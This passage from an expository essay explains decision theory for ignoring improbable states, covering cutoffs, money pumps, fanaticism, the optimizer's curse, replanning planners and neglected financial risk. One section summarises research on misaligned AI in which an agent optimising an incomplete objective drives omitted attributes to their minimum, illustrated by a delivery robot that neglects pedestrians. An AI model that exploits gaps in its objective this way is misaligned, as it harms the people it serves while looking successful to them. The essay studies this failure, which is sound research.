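Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.01, and agents ignore any state with a probability below 0.0001. An agent that treats the disaster as a single state takes it into account. But the disaster could happen in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.00001. An agent that treats each way as a separate state ignores them all and plans as if no disaster could happen.

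Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that an agent stops caring about differences among the states it has excluded, such as whether a small risk becomes much smaller, or whether the outcome is bad or far worse. It also refuses every bet on an excluded state. For example, a homeowner who had excluded fire wouldn't pay a penny for a million pounds of fire insurance.

An agent could try to avoid this problem by grouping the possibilities before applying the cutoff. Kosonen considers a rule that treats outcomes as the same unless the agent prefers one to another. If the 1,000 variants are equally bad, they count as one outcome with a probability of 0.01, and the agent considers it. But if each variant does slightly more damage than the one before, they count as separate outcomes, and the agent ignores the disaster again. Lowering the cutoff doesn't always help. Kosonen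 imagines a dart that could land on any point of a board, with a different prize for each point. Every exact point may have a probability of zero, so any positive cutoff would exclude them all.

*Tail discounting* handles this better. The agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the outcomes at each end, up to a small total probability. With a limit of 0.0001 at each end, it ignores at most the ten worst of the 1,000 variants. Dividing the disaster more finely changes almost nothing, because the limit applies to total probability.

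### Small risks that add up

Grouping the outcomes of one choice doesn't protect an agent that faces the same small risk many times, because the total risk builds up, just as the chance of leaving the kept states grows with the length of a plan. In Buffon's own example, a man has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day. His chance of dying within ten years is then about 31 per cent, even if his daily risk doesn't rise with age. If he treats each day's risk as zero, he has no reason on any day to make a will.

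Monton's cutoff is much safer in this respect. Someone who faced a 1 in 2 quadrillion risk every second for 80 years would have a total risk of only about 1 in 800,000. But if eight billion people did the same, about 10,000 of them would come to harm.

Risks also add up across people who each make a single choice. In one of Kosonen's cases, several defence systems could stop an approaching asteroid. Say there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 0.00005 chance of hitting it. If all the operators fire, they have a more than 99 per cent chance of saving the Earth. But if each operator ignores probabilities below 0.0001, they all regard firing as useless, and nobody fires if doing so has any downside.

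Monton and Nicholas Smith reply that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, applies this idea to seatbelts. The risk of dying on one drive is tiny, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100. A driver can therefore commit to wearing a seatbelt on every drive to reduce the lifetime risk, without deciding each time whether that drive's risk is large enough to matter.

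That works for the seatbelt and the will, because one person makes all the choices. The asteroid is more difficult, because there are several operators. If each operator counts the others' chances of success as well as their own, they all fire. But an operator with the only defence system on Earth would not fire, despite having the same cost and the same chance of success as each of them. So the decision depends on what other people can do, even if they are far away and the operator can't influence them.

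Evaluating choices together may also remove the reason for a cutoff. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, when considering a long series of decisions, would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This supports paying attention to small risks that recur, but it offers less support for accepting a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble, since even a long series of such gambles would almost certainly bring no win. The policy reply is therefore most plausible when the cutoff is so low that the ignored states would probably never occur in the series.

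Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes ignoring states that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than those below a probability cutoff. Abnormal states are roughly those whose occurrence would call for a special explanation. A lottery win is improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. This avoids the division objection, because dividing an ordinary event into 1,000 variants doesn't make it any less ordinary. But abnormality doesn't add up as probability does, so a million chances of an abnormal accident may make an accident likely without making it any more normal. Martin Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, claims that a revised account can answer this kind of criticism only "to an extent". Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject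 Smith's original approach, mainly because it still relies on a threshold.

### Choosing an option that is never better

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a risk analyst who compares two playground paints that are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will use the playground is below the cutoff, the analyst ranks the paints as equal, even though the safe one dominates. By the same reasoning, the analyst could skip a safety measure that costs nothing.

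An agent can avoid this mistake by using the dropped outcomes to break ties. Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. In the following example she uses an unrealistically high cutoff of 0.03 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| State | Probability | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | $10 | $100 |
| 3 | 0.01 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | 0.49 | $0 | $0 |

B dominates A, because it pays $90 more in state 2 and the same in every other state. But the agent drops the $100 prize from both options, since its probability is 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B. Once the remaining probabilities are rescaled, A has a 0.5/0.99 chance of $10 and is worth $5.05, while B has a 0.49/0.98 chance of $10 and is worth $5, so the agent picks A. In state 2, the agent counts the $10 that A pays but ignores the $100 that B pays, because $100 is an improbable prize.

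The agent could drop states instead of outcomes, and drop the same ones from both options. It would then ignore states 2 and 3, find A and B equal, and use the tie-break to choose B. But this method can lead the agent's preferences in a circle. Kosonen gives an example with a random number from 1 to 100:

| Number | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
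| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

The agent compares two options at a time, treats numbers as one state if each option pays the same on all of them, and drops any state with a probability below 0.02. When it compares X and Y, numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a probability of exactly 0.02, so the agent keeps that state and values X at $20 and Y at $10. When it compares Y and Z, number 1 is a separate state, so the agent drops it and values Y at $10 and Z at $1. When it compares Z and X, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so the agent drops both and values Z at $1 and X at nothing. It therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

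### Money pumps

Someone could exploit this agent by giving it X and then offering Z, Y and X in turn for 50 cents a trade. The agent would accept each offer and finish with X again, $1.50 poorer. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines the general method as showing that an agent would, in some situation, knowingly pay for what it could have kept for free. The method is meant to show that the agent's preferences are irrational, whether or not anyone would exploit them.

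Tail discounting avoids both the dominance problem and this circle, but Kosonen argues that it is still vulnerable to another money pump. She illustrates a similar pump with lottery tickets and agents that ignore whatever they know won't happen. Her example can be adapted to agents with a probability cutoff, using invented figures. One ticket pays $1,000 for five correct numbers, with a probability of 0.001, and the other pays $1 million for seven, with a probability of 0.00001. An agent with a cutoff of 0.0001 values the five-number ticket at $1 and the seven-number ticket at nothing.

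The agent holds the five-number ticket and knows that if it gets five numbers right, a dealer will offer to exchange it for the seven-number ticket. The chance of seven correct numbers will then have risen to 0.00001/0.001, or 0.01, so the seven-number ticket will be worth $10,000 and the agent will accept. But the agent currently considers that ticket worthless and its own worth $1, so it pays the dealer 50 cents not to make the offer, even though it could keep its ticket for free by refusing. An agent without a cutoff would value the seven-number ticket at $10 from the start and welcome the exchange.

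The underlying fault is that the agent violates *Independence*, an axiom of expected utility theory. If one prospect is better than another, a given chance of the better one should be preferable to the same chance of the worse one, as long as everything else is the same. In the example, the agent would prefer the seven-number ticket after five correct numbers, but it doesn't want a 0.001 chance of holding that ticket in that position.

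A *resolute* agent could decide now to keep its ticket and stick to that plan later. It would avoid the fee but would have to refuse an exchange that by then seemed $9,000 better. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, examines various ways of avoiding exploitation and concludes that the pump still undermines discounting. Agents that maximize unlimited expected utility can also be exploited. Kosonen's thesis describes one that holds a St Petersburg game with a slightly improved prize. Whatever finite prize it wins will be worth less to it than a new game, so it would pay $100 to exchange the prize for one. It foresees this and pays $50 in advance to prevent the offer.

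### When the stakes have no limit

Unlike a probability cutoff, an impact threshold also takes the stakes into account, so it may exclude too few states. If stakes can grow without limit, no probability is small enough to guarantee that a state will be excluded.

In *Pascal's mugging*, a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that the stranger will do this, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, so he should pay. If Pascal thought the chance was lower, the stranger could promise more days.

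Pascal might reply that bigger promises are less believable. If the probability he gives to the stranger keeping the promise falls faster than the promise grows, raising the offer makes it worth less. The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason for this when the promise involves enormous numbers of people. They can't all have control over one another's lives, so Pascal is unlikely to be the one who does. Kosonen points out that this reason is weaker if the stranger promises only to lengthen Pascal's own life.

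*Fanaticism* is the view that a gamble with any probability of winning above zero can be made better than any sure benefit by making the prize large enough. Harris gives a practical example in *Summary*. Someone with £1,500 can buy mosquito nets that will probably save a life, or support a project to simulate brains that is probably physically impossible but would have enormous value if it worked.

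Fanaticism is hard to reject because a series of trades that each look excellent can lead to it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person with one year to live. The devil offers to replace that year with a 0.999 probability of ten years, and immediate death otherwise. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die at once, with a chance of about 2 in 10²² of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

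Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must be *reckless*, *timid* or *non-transitive*. A reckless theory accepts such a gamble, and a timid one permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. An agent with Buffon's cutoff is timid only at the last trade. It accepts 9,205 trades, which reduce its chance of surviving to just over 1 in 10,000, and refuses the next one however many years it adds. The cutoff therefore limits how improbable the prize can be but doesn't prevent extreme gambles. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

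Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments concerns distant events that the agent can't affect. Kosonen presents a similar argument, illustrated here with invented numbers. An agent can save one life for certain or take a 0.1 chance of saving 11. On a distant planet, chance alone will determine how many people survive. There is a 0.1 chance that nobody does, and a 0.09 chance of each number from 1 to 10. Suppose the agent's gamble succeeds exactly when nobody survives there. The table shows the probability of each total across both worlds.

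| Total lives | If the agent saves one for certain | If the agent gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The gamble moves a probability of 0.01 from a total of 1 to a total of 11 and changes nothing else, so it is better overall. If the distant planet is irrelevant to what the agent should do, the gamble must also be better when the planet is left out. The same construction works for any probability above zero, given a large enough prize. Someone who rejects the conclusion must let the choice depend on distant events that it does not affect, including, in Wilkinson's version, events in ancient Egypt.

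The argument is powerful but not decisive. It relies on the principle that unaffected events are irrelevant. Kosonen notes that this conflicts with a basic dominance principle once prospects can have infinitely many outcomes, as the St Petersburg game does. It's hard to see why the irrelevance principle should hold only in finite cases.

A limit on how good or bad an outcome can be would also block fanaticism. If no outcome matters more than M, an impact threshold of k drops every state with a probability below k/M. With k = 1 and M = 1,000,000, it drops every state less likely than 1 in a million. But the limit leads to strange choices near the top of the scale. Kosonen shows that an agent with such a limit would rather save some very large number of lives for certain than almost certainly save a larger number, however large.

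### Ignoring a state to save work

An agent that ignores states only to save work can still accept that each of them matters. It expects its shortcuts to cause some regret, and they are justified if they save enough work to compensate for it.

The dominance objection is weak against this agent. The risk analyst already knows that one paint can cause cancer, so ignoring the danger would save no work. If the analyst didn't know, and finding out would take more work than the danger could justify, it would be sensible to choose without checking, even if one paint was dominated. Money pumps aren't evidence against the agent's values either, because its inconsistent choices come from its approximations. They can still cost it money, and an agent that meets the same dealer repeatedly has good reason to calculate more carefully.

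Division and repetition are more serious because they cause losses no matter why the agent uses a cutoff. If the pavement robot's software deletes 1,000 kinds of slide one by one, the robot will slide just as often as if its designer believed slides didn't matter.

Lundgren and Stefánsson's main argument is about bounded agents, such as a regulator deciding whether a new chemical's risk is negligible. Suppose, for illustration, that the chemical kills each exposed person with a probability of 1 in a million. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance of any death is about 0.1 per cent, and the regulator might ignore it. Across 10,000 such towns, the expected number of deaths is about ten, and at least one is almost certain. The regulator should therefore consider the whole population, present and future, and the other chemicals that people will introduce. But no bounded agent can do that, and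 trying to would defeat the purpose of ignoring small risks as a shortcut.

The argument is convincing for a regulator but less so for an agent with a limited task. A robot that will make at most 10,000 trips can keep its total chance of meeting a dropped state below 1 per cent if the states it drops have a combined probability of less than 1 in a million per trip. It needs an upper limit on the number of trips, but it doesn't have to solve the full model. A regulator has no similar limit for chemicals that haven't been invented yet. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to Aven and Seif, who still defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice.

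Limited computing power doesn't justify ignoring the mugger's offer in Pascal's mugging. Considering the offer takes a few seconds, and the expected reward is worth far more than that time, so an agent that keeps every state worth the effort of considering must also keep the one in which the mugger delivers the reward. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theories to classical mechanics, which works for objects of moderate size and speed but fails at the extremes. An agent could similarly apply an impact threshold to ordinary choices but not to the mugger's offer, but it would then need another way to decide which choices are ordinary.

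## Why do the errors tend to run in one direction?

An agent that drops states to save work accepts some errors. These errors tend to be optimistic, even when the agent drops good and bad states alike, so they don't cancel out over many decisions as balanced errors largely would. The optimism has several causes. One is that the agent chooses the plan that looks best, which is often the one whose faults it can't see.

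### The plan that hides the most

Suppose an agent compares ten plans, each of which costs exactly 20 in the full model. The truncated model omits part of each plan's cost. The omitted amounts are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10.

Suppose an agent chooses among ten plans that each have a true cost of 20, and its model omits part of each cost, an amount drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10. The average omission is 5, but the agent chooses the plan with the lowest estimated cost. Since the true costs are equal, this is the plan with the largest omission. The largest of n such omissions averages 10 × n / (n + 1), which is about 9.1 for ten plans, so the agent expects a cost of about 10.9 on average when the true cost is 20. Even if it added the average omission of 5 to every estimate, it would still expect a cost of only about 15.9.

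The agent's regret in this example is zero because every plan is equally good, and the only harm is to its budget. If one of the ten plans is replaced with one that costs 12 and has no hidden costs, the agent passes over it whenever any of the other nine has hidden costs above 8. This happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 per cent, and the agent's regret is then 8. Adding 5 to every estimate doesn't help, since it leaves the ranking unchanged.

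The earlier formula for the regret of a single decision covers every case. If the agent chooses plan x and the best plan is y, regret is the extra cost of x in the truncated model plus H(x) − H(y), the difference in hidden costs. The first part can't be positive, because the agent chose x, and regret can't be negative. It follows that

H(x) ≥ H(y)

So the chosen plan always hides at least as much as the plan the agent should have chosen.

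Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its errors average zero for any option considered alone, the recommended option tends to be worth less than its estimate. They called this the optimizer's curse. The average shortfall is the *expected disappointment*, which differs from regret because it is measured against what the agent expected, not against the best available option.

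Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their main examples. In the simplest, all the options are worth the same and the errors follow a normal distribution. The table gives the expected disappointment, measured in standard deviations of the estimates, next to the hidden cost from the illustration above.

| Number of options | Average hidden cost of the chosen plan (illustration) | Expected disappointment (Smith and Winkler) |
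|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 1.54 |

A more thorough search thus makes the forecast worse, though each further option adds less than the one before.

Equal options are the worst case for the forecast. If one option is clearly better than the others, the agent will usually pick it for good reasons. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values were a fixed gap apart, but an error in their simulation made the curse seem to fade too quickly. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives the right figures:

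| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment | As first printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With a gap of 2, the agent chooses correctly 92 per cent of the time, but on average its choice still turns out worse than estimated. This is because even the best option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate happens to be too high.

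The curse also weakens when the options share their errors. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the agent picks an option with such an estimate. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average error is zero. If all ten plans in the illustration cross the same icy bridge and the model leaves out the ice, the model omits the same amount from each, so choosing among them adds nothing to the average of 5.

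A truncated model can also avoid the curse if the hidden part of a plan's cost is unrelated to the visible part. In the illustration, the hidden part was unrelated to the *true* cost. Had it been unrelated to the *visible* cost instead, the chosen plan's hidden cost would have been 5 on average, the same as any other plan's. Selection therefore adds to the error only if plans with lower visible costs tend to have higher hidden costs. This is true of the pavement robot's trips, because the fast trip saves time by running a greater risk of a slide, which the model omits. In general, the curse is strongest where an agent can reduce a visible cost by accepting a hidden one.

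Dropping good outcomes has the opposite effect, making plans look more expensive than they are. Suppose each of the ten plans costs 20 after a hidden benefit of between 0 and 10. The agent picks the plan that looks cheapest, which is the one with the smallest hidden benefit, about 0.9 on average. That plan turns out better than estimated, but by much less than the average of 5 that a random choice would bring. If the hidden part is equally likely to be anywhere from a benefit of 5 to a cost of 5, the omissions average zero across the plans, but the chosen plan hides an average cost of about 4.1.

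Dropped outcomes can make the whole set of plans look too good or too bad, but choosing the plan that looks best always biases the agent towards disappointment. This selection also affects what the agent can learn. If the model omits a plan's benefits, the agent will probably reject the plan and never discover them. The agent tends to choose plans whose harms are omitted, and then experiences those harms. It will therefore have more bad surprises than good ones, even if its model omits harms and benefits equally.

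Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the agent already knew about such options. Suppose that plans of a certain kind cost 20 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and that the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow normal distributions, the weight on a new estimate should be

2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2

The estimate for a plan that appears to cost 12 should then be revised to 20 − 0.2 × 8, or 18.4. If the agent's prior knowledge is correct, this removes the expected disappointment. When every plan has the same weight and starting average, the adjustment improves the forecast but doesn't change the choice. It can change the choice if the agent trusts some estimates less than others. Ben-Haim asks where the agent would get the probabilities for this calculation. This is a serious difficulty for a truncated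 model, because the size of the typical error depends on the states the agent left out.

### Surprises that cannot be undone

An agent that replans can correct some of its errors after it starts to act. After a setback it only has to take a detour, and after good luck it can plan from a better position, but it cannot escape a dead end. An agent that replans well therefore recovers from most of its errors, and those that remain are mostly disastrous.

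Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe FF-Replan, a planner that shows how well replanning can work. The original version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action and passes the simplified problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. Whenever the agent reaches a state the plan did not predict, FF makes a new plan from there, using the same simplified problem.

Yoon and colleagues entered FF-Replan in the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004. For each problem, a planner had up to 30 attempts and 15 minutes in total. It sent one action at a time to a server, which simulated the result and sent back the new state. FF-Replan won, although it ignored probabilities and most of the other entries reasoned about them.

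The competition's problems help to explain this. Several involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, and a failed action in these problems did little harm. A robot that dropped a block could pick it up again. The intended outcome of each action was also the most likely one, so the simplified problem was a good guide to the real one. On problems with dead ends, such as one in which a car could get a flat tyre, FF-Replan failed in most attempts. Yoon and colleagues wrote that the planner was "completely unaware" of the outcomes that led to dead ends.

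They later built a second version that keeps every outcome but treats each as a separate action with a certain result. If a jump succeeds or fails by chance, this version has two actions, "jump and succeed" and "jump and fail", and the planner can choose between them as if it controlled chance. Pineda and Zilberstein (2014), in *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models*, point out that on a simulated racetrack, such a planner could choose not to accelerate and rely on an unlikely accident to speed up the car in the right direction. This is another case of selection, in which the planner chooses among outcomes as well as plans.

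Even so, the second version did better than the official winner when Yoon and colleagues ran it on the problems from the 2006 competition. It came first in five of the nine groups of problems and never lower than second. Three of those five groups contained dead ends. The planner succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on that year's flat-tyre problems, but Yoon and colleagues found that many of them didn't require a careful choice of route. On some that did, the planner seemed to have been lucky. So a good score on problems with dead ends doesn't show that a planner can avoid them.

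Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when a planner of this kind loses something important. They called such problems "probabilistically interesting". According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a problem must meet three conditions:

- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where two paths separate, the agent's choice of action affects how likely it is to follow each of them.
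- The agent can make a dead end less likely by choosing one action over another, at a point where it still has some chance of reaching the goal with either.

If the only path to the goal crosses thin ice, every planner that looks for a path will cross it, and reasoning about probabilities doesn't help. It also doesn't help if the dead end is equally likely whatever the agent does. The third condition also excludes actions that offer no chance of reaching the goal, since even a simple planner has no reason to take them.

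In their smallest example, a climber is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it carries a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action assumes the climb will succeed, and chooses it because that plan is shorter. A planner that may choose which outcome occurs does the same.

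A third conversion gives each outcome a penalty of −log p, where p is its probability. Adding these penalties corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total is the single most likely path to the goal. A climb without a fall then has a penalty of −log 0.6, or about 0.51, while waiting for the ladder has none, so the planner waits. This works for the climber but not for many other problems, because an action that leads to the goal along several paths, each of them unlikely, may still be the safest choice overall.

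In the *triangle tireworld*, a larger test problem, a car drives across a triangular network of roads from one corner to another. Each time it reaches a new location, it may get a flat tyre. Only some locations have a spare, and a car with a flat tyre and no spare is stuck for good. The shortest route runs along one side of the triangle and has no spares on the way, while a longer route has one at every stop.

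Trevizan and Veloso, in *Trajectory-Based Short-Sighted Probabilistic Planning*, use a version in which the chance of a flat is 0.5 per move. Problem number n has 2n moves along the short road. A flat on arrival at the goal does no harm, so the car must avoid one at the other 2n − 1 stops, and its chance of success is

0.5²ⁿ⁻¹

This is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, in problem 2 and about 3 per cent in problem 3. One policy, which uses the long route, always reaches the goal, while every other policy succeeds at most half the time.

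A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome assumes that tyres never go flat, so the spares have no value and the long route seems to waste moves. Replanning after the first flat doesn't help, because the car is already at a stop without a spare and has no useful action left. Only choosing a different road at the start could have prevented this.

Pineda and Zilberstein tested this problem with a flat-tyre probability of 0.4, so the car was more likely to avoid a flat than to get one. They compared the usual single-outcome model with one that keeps the flat and drops the safe arrival. The second column of the table shows the result of Trevizan and Veloso's formula for a probability of 0.4, and the other two columns show how often the car reached the goal in the simulations.

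| Problem | Short road, calculated | Planner assumes no flats | Planner assumes a flat every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 15% | 100% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% | 100% |
| 4 | 3% | 2% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 0% | 100% |

A planner that assumes a flat at every stop goes only where it can find a spare. Its model predicts the next state correctly less often, but it leads to the best policy. In their later paper, Pineda and Zilberstein report that this works for triangle tireworlds of every size. The single-outcome method can therefore solve a standard example of a probabilistically interesting problem if it keeps the right outcome. The error came from the rule of keeping the most likely outcome, which amounts to a probability cutoff.

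Always keeping the worst outcome can make a planner perform badly, as Pineda and Zilberstein found on the racetrack, where the car sometimes fails to accelerate or accelerates in the wrong direction. Even the best choice of one outcome per action led to costs between 14 and 29 per cent above the optimum, depending on the finishing line. Keeping two outcomes per action reduced the excess to between 1 and 7 per cent. Keeping the most likely outcomes was better than keeping the least likely in a block-stacking problem, but worse in a travel problem.

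Expecting the worst can also make a solvable problem look hopeless. If the planner drops every outcome that brings the agent closer to its goal, the truncated model contains dead ends that don't exist in the full one, and the planner finds no plan. FF-Replan failed every attempt at a travel problem in 2004 for a similar reason, although it dropped the outcome it needed because that outcome was not the most likely. Pineda and Zilberstein found no general rule for choosing which outcome to keep. They tried the options on small problems of the same kind and compared the results, which works if the larger problems have the same structure.

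### Spending what the objective leaves out

Plans with few visible drawbacks often have larger hidden ones, because agents can trade one thing for another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies such trades when the agent's objective leaves something out. In the paper, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. The person gives an agent an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase that objective.

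Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, the agent drives every attribute missing from the objective down to its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as any of these attributes is above its minimum, the agent can take resources from it and use them to raise an attribute that is in the objective.

An invented example shows how this affects the person. A delivery robot divides ten units of effort among speed, careful handling of parcels and courtesy to pedestrians. The owner values each at the square root of the effort it receives, so the first units of effort on each add the most value. The robot's objective includes speed and handling but not courtesy. At the start, courtesy receives eight units, and speed and handling receive one each.

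| Effort on speed, handling and courtesy | Value in the robot's objective | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 8 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The incomplete objective works well at first, because the robot was neglecting speed and handling. Past the middle row, each improvement in the robot's score makes the owner worse off, and the owner ends up with less than at the start. An owner who checked the robot only during the early improvement would have no reason to suspect that the objective was incomplete.

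The final loss here is moderate because a square root can't fall below zero. If the owner valued each attribute at the logarithm of the effort, the loss would grow without limit as courtesy approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective endlessly makes the person's utility arbitrarily low.

An incomplete objective is different from a truncated model, though the resulting behaviour can look the same. A robot with an incomplete objective may have a full model and predict exactly how many pedestrians it will annoy, but ignore that prediction when it chooses. A robot with a truncated model may annoy them even if it has its owner's full objective, because its model doesn't connect speed with annoyance.

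The two faults need different repairs. The second robot's objective already gives weight to pedestrians, but its model leaves out how its actions affect them, so adding pedestrians to the model would fix it. The same change wouldn't fix the first robot, and could even make it worse by revealing new ways to gain speed at pedestrians' expense. That robot needs its objective corrected.

The two robots' errors also leave different evidence. If the second robot can observe the pedestrians' complaints, it will find more than its model predicted and may conclude that something is missing. The first robot predicted the complaints correctly, so nothing in its experience suggests an error. Only the owner can notice the problem, by comparing the result with what they wanted.

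An omission causes the same kind of overuse when the plan consumes something the model doesn't track. Suppose the owner and the robot both value a charged battery, but the model assumes that every trip uses the same amount of charge. Fast trips then look better than they are, and the robot will keep using extra charge to save time. The trips that look best in the model because they take the least time also use the most extra charge, which makes the optimizer's curse more severe.

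This happens only when the attributes compete. If careful handling also made the robot more courteous, improving its handling would improve its courtesy, even with courtesy missing from the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases by assuming that raising any attribute uses up shared resources. The harm is also smaller when the agent has few options or stops early, as in the middle row of the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the objective as the agent works, or by using an objective that refers to the whole state.

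### When everyone drops the same state

When many agents plan separately, their errors may partly offset one another. Suppose 100 agents each overlook a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The total averages 500 whether or not the costs are independent. If they are independent, its standard deviation is only about 29, so a bank or insurer that serves all the agents can prepare for it. If every agent overlooks the same cost, the standard deviation is about 289, and the total could be close to 1,000.

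Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012), in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, model a financial crisis in which all investors neglect the same unlikely state. In their model, the economy may grow, slow down or fall into a deep recession. Investors want securities that are certain to pay a fixed amount, but there are too few traditional safe bonds. Banks and other intermediaries therefore create substitutes by buying risky assets and selling claims on the part of the income that seems safe.

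In a hypothetical example, a risky asset pays 120 if the economy grows, 90 in a slowdown and 50 in a recession, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. Investors who consider all three states know that it could pay as little as 50. Investors who consider only the two most likely states believe that it will pay at least 90. Intermediaries with 1,000 of these assets can sell claims that promise 90,000 in total, although only 50,000 of this is safe.

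In the model of Gennaioli and colleagues, the intermediaries don't have to be deceiving anyone, because they may neglect the recession too. They design financial claims that look safe in the states investors have in mind, which favours claims whose risks all lie in the neglected state.

Suppose bad news then raises the probability of a recession to 0.2, and investors start to think about it. They see that a claim promising 90 guarantees only 50, so they try to sell and move back into traditional bonds. The remaining buyers are intermediaries willing to take risks. The claim is still worth 82 on average (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50), but if these buyers have only 60,000 to spend on 1,000 claims, the price drops to 60, and investors lose a third of their money before any asset has failed to pay.

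If investors had considered the recession from the start, intermediaries could have sold them claims promising only 50 per asset. Those claims would have stayed safe after the bad news, and nobody would have had to sell. The crisis therefore depends on how many claims the intermediaries issued while investors ignored the recession. Gennaioli and colleagues emphasise that the crisis can happen even if nobody has borrowed money, whereas many other accounts of financial crises treat borrowing as essential.

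The error runs in one direction because investors want safety. They treat an asset as safe only up to the amount it pays in the worst state they consider. Neglecting recession therefore raises the apparently safe amount from 50 to 90. If investors neglected growth instead, that amount would stay at 50, and intermediaries would issue no extra claims.

Gennaioli and colleagues connect the model with the mortgage-backed securities that collapsed in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Many investors treated the highest-rated securities as almost risk-free, and few had planned for a nationwide fall in US house prices. The model fits these events, but so do other explanations. Some buyers and sellers may have understood the danger and accepted it because they earned bonuses in good years or expected a government rescue. It is hard to tell from prices and quantities alone whether people ignored a state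 or had no reason to care about it. Evidence about what investors believed at the time would be a better test.

The model's crisis would be smaller if investors neglected different states. Someone who remembered the recession could refuse the new claims or bet against them, and their price would reflect some of the danger earlier. But this correction may be slow. If the invented recession has a 2 per cent chance each year, the chance of ten years without one is 82 per cent. During those years, investors who ignore it earn as much as they expected, and anyone who pays to bet against the claims loses money.

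## What do people leave out when they plan?

Psychologists can study neglected states more directly than economists can from market prices. They give people a problem in a laboratory, watch what people look at and test what they remember. People planning a route through a maze mostly keep track of the obstacles that affect it. In other tasks, people overlook a reward because it comes after a loss, or act as though a rare outcome would never occur.

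### Choosing which obstacles to represent

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, model a person who plans with only some of a maze's obstacles in mind, then follows the plan in the real maze. The value of keeping a given set of obstacles is

value = − (steps taken in the real maze) − (number of obstacles kept)

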